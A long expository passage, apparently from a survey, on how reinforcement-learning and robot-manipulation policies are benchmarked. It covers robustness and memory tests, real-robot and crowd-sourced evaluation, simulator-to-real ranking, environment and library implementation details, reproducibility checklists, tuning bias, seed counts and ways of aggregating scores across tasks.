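The changes worth testing depend on the claim. A 50-degree camera move matters little to a factory that bolts its camera to a frame, but it matters to a company selling a model for use in many homes. For a buyer, the tolerances that Cui and colleagues list may be more useful than an average. For instance, $\pi_{0.5}$ keeps a success rate of at least 80% when the scene camera turns by up to 15 degrees in place, or moves by up to 10 degrees around the table. A paper should also state whether the model was trained on the same kinds of change.

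### When the camera no longer shows the answer

In most LIBERO tasks, the current images contain all the information the arm needs. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA-Robo, 32 tasks that require memory, built on the third version of ManiSkill. In one, a ball is visible for five steps before three mugs cover the possible positions, and the arm has to touch the mug covering the ball. In another, a coloured cube is visible for five steps, and after five more steps the arm has to pick the same colour from three, five or nine cubes. Other tasks require remembering several objects or their order.

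The researchers first trained PPO with access to the full state, including the hidden answer. It solved every task, so the arm can make the required movements, and any failure with normal observations must have another cause. They then gave PPO only camera images and joint positions. With a reward for progress, a version with memory did better than one without when there were three colours, but both scored close to zero with five or nine. With a reward only for success, neither version solved even the three-colour task.

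Vision-language-action models did little better. After training on 250 demonstrations per task, $\pi_0$ chose the right colour in 35%, 22% and 15% of attempts with three, five and nine cubes. Random guessing would give 33%, 20% and 11%.

On the easiest version, OpenVLA's success rate was 59% when it planned eight actions at a time and 21% when it planned four. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a longer plan lets the model act on what it saw earlier. This makes sense for the mugs, because the arm can start moving towards the ball while the ball is still visible. The explanation is less complete for the cubes, because an eight-action plan made at the start ends before the choices appear. The arm's position may have served as a reminder of the colour. Either way, a success rate above chance on these tasks doesn't prove that the network has a memory.

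A small test on a real arm showed the same pattern. The model $\pi_{0.5}$ did well when everything was visible and much worse when the task required memory of something hidden.

### On a real robot, someone has to put the bowl back

A simulator restores a scene to its exact starting state almost instantly. On a real table, somebody has to put the bowl back after every attempt, and it won't be in exactly the same spot. If an attempt and its reset take one minute, 500 attempts take more than eight hours. At that rate, the 881,500 attempts in LIBERO-RIG would take 20 months without a break.

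Conditions also drift during a long test. Daylight changes, gripper pads wear down and someone bumps a camera. A laboratory that tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon can mistake the effect of the light for a difference between the policies. Alternating between the policies makes this less likely. The person running the test may also have to judge whether a bowl leaning on the rim of a plate counts as placed. Writing down the rule in advance helps, as does keeping that person from knowing which policy is running.

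*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (Mahmood, Korenkevych and colleagues, 2018) reported one of the first large tests of reinforcement learning on physical robots. The researchers ran four learning algorithms on an industrial arm, a single motor and a small wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The six tasks used joint readings and simple sensors but no cameras. The tests included more than 450 training runs, which took over 950 hours in total.

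The hardware caused problems that a simulator would not have shown. Soft Q-learning explored so rapidly that it often overheated the motor, ending overnight runs. The wheeled robots twisted their cables, which someone had to untangle. Two faulty sensors on one of these robots always read zero, so the researchers ran each algorithm equally often on both robots.

Repeated runs with the same seed gave similar results on four of the five tasks checked for repeatability. The choice of hyperparameters often mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Hand-written controllers did better than the learned policies overall, by a large margin on some tasks. The learned policies were more competitive when the robot had to dock with its charger, a task for which a good controller is hard to write by hand.

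The way the robot was reset also affected scores in the docking task. After a failure, the robot tried to return to its charger with a built-in routine and, if that worked, started the next attempt facing the charger. After a success, it started at an angle, which was harder. A better policy therefore faced harder starts more often, so the scores understated its lead over a worse one.

### Blind comparisons at seven universities

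Today's general-purpose models can attempt many tasks in rooms they have never seen, and no single laboratory can test them in enough places. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing over seven universities. Each had the same type of Franka arm, with a camera on the wrist and one or more around the table. An evaluator chose a scene and an instruction, then ran two policies in turn from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which was better. A rating model, extended to allow for differences between tasks, turned these preferences into a ranking.

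In the first study, evaluators made 612 comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, they ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these attempts and used this ranking as the reference. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched the reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

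This is good evidence that a narrow set of tasks can misrank general-purpose policies. But the test somewhat favoured RoboArena's method, because its comparisons used the same tasks as the reference ranking and supplied two-sevenths of the attempts in that ranking. A fairer test would compare both methods with a reference ranking from new tasks.

RoboArena now includes many more policies. *AnyRank* (October 2026) ranks 15 of them by RoboArena preferences. *MESA* (November 2026) found that $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_0$-FAST led the methods it compared. An undated blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, reports newer models near the top, including DreamZero and a model from the start-up Spirit, though Spirit's position was based on few comparisons.

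Teams have a reason to sign up for RoboArena because they earn tests of their own policy by evaluating others, but the post also reports that some teams didn't finish all their assigned evaluations. Missing results can distort the ranking if evaluators tend to stop when a particular policy does badly. RoboArena now marks policies with few comparisons. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a newer project of this kind, also notes that RoboArena uses only one type of robot and that its open choice of tasks makes it hard to study the effect of a single change.

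### Can a simulator predict the real ranking?

Laboratories could avoid most testing on real robots if simulated results predicted real ones. SIMPLER, which Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), tests this with simulated copies of real robot setups. The copies imitate the scene's appearance and the controller's response. Policies trained on real data attempt the same tasks in simulation and on real robots, and the study found a strong correlation between the results.

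Correlation alone can hide mistakes in the ranking, so SIMPLER also uses a measure called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy $i$, it looks for other policies that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference in their real success rates:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \text{ misranked with } i} |R_i - R_j|$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and a policy with no ranking errors contributes zero. Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 58% and 20% of real attempts. A simulator that swaps the first two in its ranking has an MMRV of $(2+2+0)/3$, or 1.3 points. One that swaps the last two has an MMRV of $(0+38+38)/3$, or 25.3 points. A ranking error therefore raises the MMRV far more when it would lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

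A single policy can account for a high correlation between predicted and real performance. *AnyRank* used a video model, which generates what the cameras would show, to predict how seven policies would perform in RoboArena. The correlation with real results was high overall, but it depended on one policy, PG-Bin, and the predictions gave little help in ranking the other six. A separate set of 20 real attempts per policy was also a poor guide to their order, so part of the difficulty may be that these six perform similarly.

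NVIDIA reports that the ranking on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *MESA* also found a broadly similar ranking in its own simulator, but it compared RoboArena's policies with versions of the same models trained on simulated data. The policies trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to rank. *MESA* therefore offers some evidence that model designs that do better in simulation also do better in reality, but it doesn't show that a particular trained policy's results in simulation predict how it will behave on a real robot.

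Other projects combine the two approaches. Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *RobotArena ∞*, rebuild real scenes in simulation and ask people which policy did better. *RoboDojo* (2026) has separate leaderboards for simulation and real robots. In simulation, it also tests three expert human operators under the same time limits and success rules as the policies, which helps show whether a low score comes from the policy or the task.

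Scores on its simulated leaderboard have risen quickly. On August 4, 2026, the top-ranked policy, G0.5, succeeded in 14.9% of attempts, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). By September 10, the best specialized policy had reached 19.3%, and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model. In late October, *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) listed 84.4% for its own system. The entries didn't all use the same seeds, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

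The average also hides large differences between the systems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 4% of tasks that require precision, compared with 17% for the specialized policy ranked just below it. On open-ended tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31% and the specialized policy in 2%. Someone who needs a robot to insert plugs would therefore choose the specialized policy, despite its lower rank.

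## Choosing the code and fixing the settings

The robot-arm studies changed cameras and control rates on purpose. In ordinary experiments, such settings often change by accident when someone installs a different library or a newer version of the environment. Two groups can then report using the same algorithm and benchmark but measure different things.

### Two commands

OpenAI Gym reduced every environment to two commands. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a `done` flag that marks the end of the episode. Brockman and colleagues specified only the environment and left the agent to the user, so that any learning code could connect to it.

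Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe as Gym's updated and maintained version, keeps the two commands but replaces `done` with two flags:

```python
obs, info = env.reset(seed=1)
while True:
    action = policy(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    if terminated or truncated:
        break
```

With several agents, the program also needs a rule for when each one moves. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) presents a library in which agents normally move one at a time, each after seeing the result of the previous move. A parallel version collects all the agents' actions at once, as most earlier multi-agent software did.

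Having all agents act at once can hide bugs, because the computer still processes their actions in some order. In Cleanup, a grid game, agents clean a polluted river by firing beams that stop at the first dirty tile. If one agent's beam cleans a near tile, the next agent's beam can pass over it and clean the tile behind. Swapping the agents' numbers changes the order, and the far tile stays dirty even though each agent's position and action are the same. This bug went unnoticed for years. Having agents take turns makes the order visible, though it doesn't make it fair.

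Terry and colleagues also swapped two lines of code in a pursuit game, so that the program checked for captures before the prey moved away. On average over four training runs, one algorithm's reward rose by 22% and PPO's by 16%. They attribute the gain to a less random reward. Some of the gain may have come from making the game easier, since the prey could no longer escape before the check.

### When the clock runs out

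Gymnasium uses two flags to distinguish an episode that ends because of something in the environment (`terminated`) from one that reaches a time limit set by the experimenter (`truncated`). In Hopper, a fall sets `terminated`, and reaching step 1,000 sets `truncated`.

Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, the discounted return still to come. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

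$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{after a true ending} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat V(s')$ is the current estimate for the next state. If a robot earns 1 point per step and could walk forever, its value with $\gamma = 0.99$ is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. When a time limit ends the episode, the correct target for the last step is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. Code that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1. The robot's observations don't include the time, so the same upright pose usually gets a target of 100 but sometimes gets 1. The error grows as the agent improves, because more of its episodes reach the limit.

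In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper with the correct target and episodes of only 200 steps. The agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

The formula assumes that the task itself has no deadline. If the deadline is part of the task, the time limit is a true ending and the agent should see how much time remains. When Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the observations, the simulated Hopper robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This helps it cover the most ground in a fixed time, but it is useless for a robot that has to keep going. A paper should state whether the deadline is part of its task.

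### A library for each purpose

Gym and Gymnasium supply the environments, and other libraries supply the learning algorithms.

| Library | Main purpose | Organization | Suits someone who wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | Reliable versions of standard algorithms such as PPO, DQN and SAC | Shared modules | Run a known baseline on a new environment |
| CleanRL | Reading and changing an algorithm | One file per algorithm | See or alter every step |
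| Dopamine | Research on DQN and its variants | A small set of modules | Compare value-based methods, especially on Atari |

When all of an algorithm's code is in one file, a reader can follow it from the wrappers to the last update. But these files repeat much of the same code, so whoever corrects a mistake in one has to find the same lines in the others. In a modular library, a correction to shared code reaches every algorithm that uses it, and there are fewer accidental differences between those algorithms. But users can miss settings in files they never open.

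Researchers also often use "modular" to mean that each component of a method can be switched on and off to measure its effect. A single file can provide these switches, and splitting the code into many files does not guarantee them.

### The same game through different wrappers

Wrappers determine much of what an Atari agent sees and does. Besides frame stacking (the number of recent images the network receives), Castro varied three other settings while training DQN, with five seeds each, and found that these too could greatly change scores.

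- *Frame skipping* repeats each action for a number of frames, now usually four. A larger number means fewer decisions per second and slower reactions.
- *The action set* can contain all 18 joystick actions or only those that do something different in the particular game. Phoenix needs only eight. Most libraries use the smaller set by default, which gives the agent less to learn.
- *Loss of a life* can count as the end of an episode, even when the player has lives left.

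CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode at each lost life by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Treating a lost life as a true ending changes the value target above, because the agent learns to expect no reward after it, which makes dying look worse than it is. So comparing CleanRL's PPO with Dopamine's DQN at their default settings tests the algorithms under different rules for when an episode ends.

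The published score also shouldn't be calculated using the rule that ends training episodes. If an agent earns 100 points on each of a game's five lives, counting each life as an episode gives a score of 100 instead of 500.

The harness around a language model is a wrapper too, and on ARC-AGI-3 two of its settings nearly tripled a score.

### How much of PPO is in the paper

Some influential settings are in the algorithm's own code. PPO was designed as a simpler replacement for TRPO, an older method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO scored higher, and researchers usually credited its clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much.

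In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine further details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper hardly mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescaled rewards and set the network's initial weights in a special way. They tested four of the nine, switching them on and off in all 16 combinations. Rescaling rewards, setting the initial weights this way and lowering the learning rate during training each made a clear difference.

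They then trained both algorithms with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between the first and last rows. On Hopper, it puts PPO 470 points ahead of TRPO, but the lead shrinks to 47 when TRPO uses the same details. On Humanoid, the same change takes PPO from 220 points ahead to 224 behind.

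Engstrom and colleagues show that implementation details often matter more than the algorithm, so a new method and its baseline should have the same ones. They also conclude that the choice between PPO and TRPO doesn't seem to matter significantly once the details are equal, but their results don't quite support this. With the details, the two algorithms' 95% intervals don't overlap on either Walker2d or Humanoid. TRPO also had an advantage, because they searched for its best combination of details and added one that PPO didn't have. The Humanoid scores are all below the 5,000 that an agent would earn by standing still for a whole episode, so they come from agents that fall early.

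### Five programs called PPO

If implementation details matter, two libraries' versions of one algorithm may not be the same method. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, identified 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. They then trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with matching hyperparameters, running each one five times per game, for 1,400 runs in all.

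Half of the runs with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original Baselines beat the human tester, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou. Tianshou's developers traced the library's poor results to a misleading code example in its repository. The algorithm may therefore have been sound, but a user who followed the example would still have got poor results.

The three better versions performed about equally overall but differed significantly on nine games. The differences arose partly because Baselines let an episode run beyond 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, while the other two ended it there.

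| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The common limit removed the significant differences on the first three games but not on the other six, including Chopper Command. Developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later found two more inconsistencies that might explain the remaining six, one in the handling of time limits. A few of the nine differences may also be due to chance, because 56 tests at the 5% level produce about three false positives on average, but the gap on Chopper Command is far too large to be one of them.

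Hundal and colleagues also repeated an older study that had recommended settings for DDPG, a continuous-control algorithm, on HalfCheetah. They used the Stable-Baselines3 version instead of the original study's code. The recommended batch size still came out best, but the recommended network was no longer better than a smaller one, and the recommended reward scale was no better than the alternatives. These last two results changed from a win to a tie, so "flipped", the word Hundal and colleagues use, is too strong. With five runs per setting, they could also have missed a modest advantage. Still, a reader who adopted the recommended network and reward scale in another library would have had little reason to expect the promised gain.

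### New rewards under an old name

Gym included a version number in every environment's name, as in CartPole-v0, to be raised whenever the environment's behaviour changed. Meta-World did not follow this practice when, at some point after its release, new reward functions overwrote the old ones. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10.

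Papers went on comparing scores from both. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several methods under each set of rewards, with ten seeds. These are success rates in per cent on the ten-task version. The published scores all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE:

| Method | Published | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
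| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE leads Soft Modularization by 17 points. But MOORE was trained with the new rewards, while the score given for Soft Modularization almost exactly matches its result under the old ones. When both methods use the same rewards, MOORE's lead disappears. However, the reruns of MOORE and PaCo scored about 5 and 12 points below their published results, so the new code may understate their performance.

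The change affected some methods more than others. MAML, which learns a starting point from which it can adapt quickly, did about as well with either set of reward functions. RL², which receives past rewards as an input, did much worse with the old set. No simple conversion can therefore put old and new scores on the same scale. McLean and colleagues kept both sets in their release and let the user choose.

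### Errors that produce plausible numbers

A version number helps only if someone knows that the behaviour has changed. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own benchmark, in which agents assign electric cars to charging stations in simulated traffic in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which had stopped the program or produced obviously impossible output.

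- The agents and the charging stations drew random numbers from the same generator. DQN used up to 64 per learning step and the random baseline one, so the stations failed at different times even with the same seed.
- A limit on the reward, meant for one arm of an experiment, also applied in the other.
- The code scaled the driving distance down twice, which shrank the penalty for detours to about one ten-thousandth of its intended size.
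- The program counted a rejected car again every second. In one set of runs it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode with only 75 cars.
- The documentation described 17 inputs to the network, but the network received 13. Networks trained with 13 and with 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of situations.

Moumni and colleagues then ran 56 experiments to see whether the shared generator had distorted an earlier comparison of two reward designs. The generator had altered the timing of station failures, but they detected no change in the conclusion. This is weak reassurance, because no effect, however large, could have passed their corrected test. With seven pairs of seeds, the smallest possible p-value was 1/64, or 0.016, while the threshold after correcting for eight tests was 0.006. Even without the correction, the results showed nothing striking.

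This was one project, so we can't infer from it how common such errors are, but a few simple checks could help catch them. One is to run two different agents with the same seed and confirm that the random events outside their control are identical. Another is to print the range of each reward term during a short run. It is also useful to compare every counter with the number of things it is supposed to count, and the size of the network's input with the size in the paper.

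### Simulators on graphics chips

Deep learning uses graphics chips to train networks, while the environment traditionally runs on the computer's main processor. Newer simulators such as Craftax, SMAX and ManiSkill3 run the environment on the graphics chip too. This lets them run hundreds or thousands of copies in parallel and avoids moving observations between processors.

This shortens the wait for a result. It doesn't make the agent learn more from each step. The gain also depends on how much of the training time the simulation took in the first place. If that share is $f$ and the simulator becomes $k$ times faster, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

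$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Speeding up a simulator 100 times makes training 4.8 times faster if simulation took 80% of the training time, but only 1.4 times faster if it took 30%.

Running copies in parallel on ordinary processors helps less predictably. Towers and colleagues found that giving each copy of the simple CartPole task its own process was slower than running the copies one after another, because managing the processes took longer than the simulation. On the heavier Lunar Lander task, separate processes were faster on a laptop with 128 GB of memory but slower on a weaker machine.

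Running more copies can also affect learning. An update that uses 2,048 steps can take them from one robot over 2,048 steps or from 2,048 robots over one step each. The second batch is more varied but contains much less information about each action's later effects. A speed comparison should therefore report final scores as well as steps per second.

An environment usually has to be rewritten to run on a GPU, and the copy can differ from the original in its physics, rounding, starting states or reward. Even a small change in reward can alter what a team learns, as with enemy healing in SMAClite. One way to compare two versions is to put both in the same state, apply the same action and check that the next observation, reward and end flags match. Comparing long sequences is less informative for walking robots, because tiny rounding differences grow with every contact with the ground. Training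 a policy in one version and testing it in the other is also a useful check. A copy that passes these checks still needs its own name in the results table.

### Runs that others can inspect

*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) collects about 25,000 training runs from many libraries, which together took more than eight years of computing time. Each run comes with all its hyperparameters, the exact software versions, the command that started it and the seed. The archive also stores the full learning curve, internal measurements such as the network's error, and the load on the machine. For CleanRL runs, a tool prints the commands that rebuild the software and repeat the run.

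Huang and colleagues used it to test a change to how PPO computes targets for its value estimates. They took the existing Stable-Baselines3 runs as the baseline and trained only the new variant, three times in each of 15 environments. The variant did worse on Atari and about as well on the other tasks.

They want researchers to reuse archived runs instead of repeating baselines, while McLean and colleagues, after their experience with Meta-World, want researchers to run baselines themselves. The two positions conflict little, because Meta-World's problems came from copying numbers out of tables that didn't record the reward version, and an archived run does record its software. It makes sense to reuse archived runs when the versions match, after repeating one or two of them to check that the local setup gives similar results.

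Training often can't be repeated exactly, because some neural-network operations give slightly different results on another machine or with another software version. In *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss (2022) therefore stored only the environment's starting settings and the agent's actions. If the environment is deterministic, anyone can replay these and recompute the score without any training. For a million steps of Pong, the stored data took up 7.5 megabytes instead of 95 gigabytes, and the replay took 6% of the training time. Rounding errors caused 5 of 100 replays of a two-legged walking robot to fail. A successful replay proves that the actions earned the score, but not that the algorithm in the paper chose them.

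### What to publish

Rerunning the code and confirming the finding are different jobs. Anyone who reran the original charging benchmark would have got thousands of rejections again, because the rerun would have repeated the error. To rerun an experiment, another group needs:

1. The full name and version of the environment, any local changes to it, and the version of the game file or physics engine underneath.
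2. Every wrapper, in order, with its values. For Atari, these include frame skipping, frame stacking, the action set, sticky actions, reward clipping and the life-loss rule.
3. The time limit, and whether the learner treats it as a true ending.
4. The code for training and testing, with the exact revision and the command for each run.
5. All hyperparameters, including defaults that nobody changed, the number of parallel environments, and the discount factors used for training and scoring.
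6. The seeds, listed separately for the environment and the agent.
7. The version of every software package, and the type of processor and graphics chip.
8. The score of every run, including failed ones, with the final network weights and, where replay works, the starting settings and actions.

To confirm the finding with new code and new seeds, the group also needs:

1. The claim in words that don't depend on the code: which method beats which, on what tasks, with how much training and by how much.
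2. A description of the method from which a stranger could write it again, including details like reward scaling.
3. The tuning procedure for every method, baselines included, with the ranges tried and the computing time spent.
4. Results in which the baseline has the same code-level details as the new method.
5. The settings that the result is known to depend on, and the size of difference below which the original group would accept that the claim had failed.

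## Running a comparison that can support its conclusion

Two groups can use the same code and the same environment and still disagree about which algorithm is better. Training depends partly on chance, and a method's score depends on how much effort went into tuning it. A comparison is easier to defend if the researchers make their decisions in this order, before they see any test results:

1. Write down the claim.
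2. Choose some tasks for tuning and keep them apart from the test tasks.
3. Give every method the same tuning budget.
4. Choose the number of training runs.
5. Score every run by the same rule and report the uncertainty.

"A is better than B" is too vague for the first step. It could mean that A scores higher on certain tasks after an expert has tuned both methods, or that A does better on a new task without any tuning. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, argue that the usual procedure, which tunes each method and then tests it, can't show which method does better on a new task without tuning. Their extreme example is an algorithm that treats every number in its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning alone would find an excellent policy, and the algorithm would look perfect without learning anything.

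To test for ease of use, they require each algorithm to include a rule for setting its own hyperparameters. In their experiments, the rule was to draw hyperparameters at random from a stated range for each run. This gives a fair estimate of the performance a newcomer would get, but it is the wrong test for a company that will spend months tuning one system.

### A "highly tuned" baseline

SimPLe, an Atari method that Kaiser and colleagues introduced in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), shows how much unequal tuning can matter. It learns to predict a game's next screen and reward, then trains PPO mostly on those predictions. It used about 100,000 real steps per game and 15.2 million simulated ones. The paper reported that SimPLe needed less data than a "highly tuned" Rainbow on almost all of 26 games.

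Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow on one game, Pong, for 1 million steps, about ten times as many as in the comparison. The winning settings made Rainbow collect 20,000 steps of experience before it started learning, which is 2% of a million-step run but 20% of a 100,000-step run. Three of the chosen values were the highest that the search had tried, which Patterson and colleagues treat as a sign that the range may be too narrow. By contrast, Kaiser and colleagues compared several versions of their own method, SimPLe, across all the games.

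*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) compares SimPLe with a version of Rainbow whose settings were suited to short runs. This Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps, updated its network at every step instead of every fourth, and looked 20 rewards ahead instead of three. With five seeds per game, it matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, its median was about 25% higher, and it scored higher on 17 of the 26 games.

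Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further and gave Rainbow eight updates per step. His version and SimPLe won 13 games each, but his trained in less than a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

The original comparison couldn't show that the learned model caused SimPLe's advantage on Atari, because SimPLe also updated its policy far more often for each real step. Learned models may still be useful on Atari. Both retuned versions of Rainbow also had an advantage, because the researchers already knew the scores they had to beat.

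To give methods equal tuning budgets, it is better to fix the total number of training runs or the total computing time than the number of values tried per hyperparameter. Trying three values of each gives 729 combinations to a method with six hyperparameters and nine to a method with two. The tuning runs should also be as long as the test runs, or the search may choose settings that suit a different run length, as it did for Rainbow.

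### The best of a hundred identical settings

Tuning raises reported scores even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a method's true average score is 100 with every setting, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. If a researcher tries ten settings with five runs each and reports the best average, it will be about 114. With 100 settings, it will be about 122. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias, and it favors researchers who try more settings.

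The standard remedy is to run the chosen setting again with new seeds and report only the new scores, which in this example would average about 100. But with five runs per setting, the search may still pick the wrong one, and a hundred further runs would then give a precise estimate of a second-rate setting's performance rather than the best the method can do. Repeating the whole search with new seeds would show how much the choice varies, but would take much more computation. Patterson and colleagues still consider the two-stage procedure a reasonable start and much better than tuning by hand.

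### Two groups of five runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the same code and hyperparameters, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over the course of training, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$, which many papers would have reported as a clear improvement.

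The experiment shows only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so it proves that seeds alone can produce such a gap, but not how often they do. The result was still alarming because, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Some papers also reported only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average about 0.74 standard deviations above the true mean. A researcher who did this for a new method but not for the baseline could report a sizable improvement even if the two methods performed equally well.

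How many runs are enough depends on the size of the difference that the claim needs. If single runs have standard deviation $s$ and the smallest difference worth detecting is $d$, a common approximation for the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

An 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation at the 5% level requires about 16 runs per method. A difference of half a standard deviation requires about 64. A few pilot runs can provide a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

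The formula assumes that scores form something like a bell curve, which is often untrue. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and found that about 5% of the runs ended with very low scores. This is the chance that an experiment contains none of those failures:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 30 | 21% |
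| 59 | 5% |

Patterson and colleagues suggest about 20 runs to capture the variation in this case and 30 to estimate the average. According to the table, even 30 runs would miss the failures about a fifth of the time, so supporting a claim that a method is reliable requires more than 30.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has located the average, not how much individual runs vary, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of all runs, and it doesn't shrink to zero. The tolerance interval is more useful to someone who plans to train one agent and use it. In 1,000 runs of DQN on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the average return was about −425. Most agents scored about −450 and some about −250, so the average described few of them.

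The time limit can hide failures too. When Patterson and colleagues shortened the limit on a Mountain Car episode from 10,000 steps to 200, another algorithm's average improved and its runs looked much more alike. The short limit stopped bad episodes before they could accumulate much negative reward.

### One number from many tasks

Suppose a method has these normalized scores, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human tester:

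0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 12.5

The mean is $16/8 = 2.0$, which suggests a player twice as good as the human, although only one score is above 1. The median is halfway between 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.55. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest:

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8}{4} = 0.575$$

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean over all runs on all tasks. Like the median, it leaves out the 12.5, but it uses more of the data. If the 0.2 and the 0.4 both fell to 0, the median would still be 0.55, while the interquartile mean would drop to 0.475.

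They also propose the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score. With a target of 1, the shortfalls here are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, which average 0.44. In this measure, very high scores can't make up for low ones.

The interquartile mean also has a weakness. It drops the worst quarter of runs, so it leaves out rare disasters. If the lowest score were −10 instead of 0, the mean would fall to 0.75, but the interquartile mean would still be 0.575. Patterson and colleagues found rare disasters in DQN on nearly every environment they tried. Some agents in Lunar Lander flew off into space, and some in a grid world learned to jump off a cliff immediately.

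Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for large collections such as Atari, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. For a single task, they warn against using it just to reduce the number of runs. A paper that uses it should also report the share of runs that failed, with failure defined in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues also show why every method has to be scored by the same rule. Some papers report the average score at the end of training, and others report the best score reached at any point. Agarwal's team applied the scoring rule of a method called CURL to the first of the two retuned Rainbows. That Rainbow's score rose far above CURL's published score, so CURL had looked better mainly because of how its designers scored it.

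### Who chose the weights?

An average over tasks also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose two methods have these scores:

| | Maze | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.65. If the designers add two more mazes that are nearly the same as the first, mazes count for three-quarters of the total. A then averages 0.75 and B 0.625, so A wins even though neither method has changed.

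When scores are divided by those of a reference algorithm, the choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose algorithm A scores 20 and 10 on two tasks, and algorithm B scores 10 and 20. If A is the reference, B averages 1.25 and A averages 1. If B is the reference, A averages 1.25 and B averages 1. Jordan and colleagues (2020) point out that averages of such ratios can put algorithms in almost any order, depending on which one is the reference.

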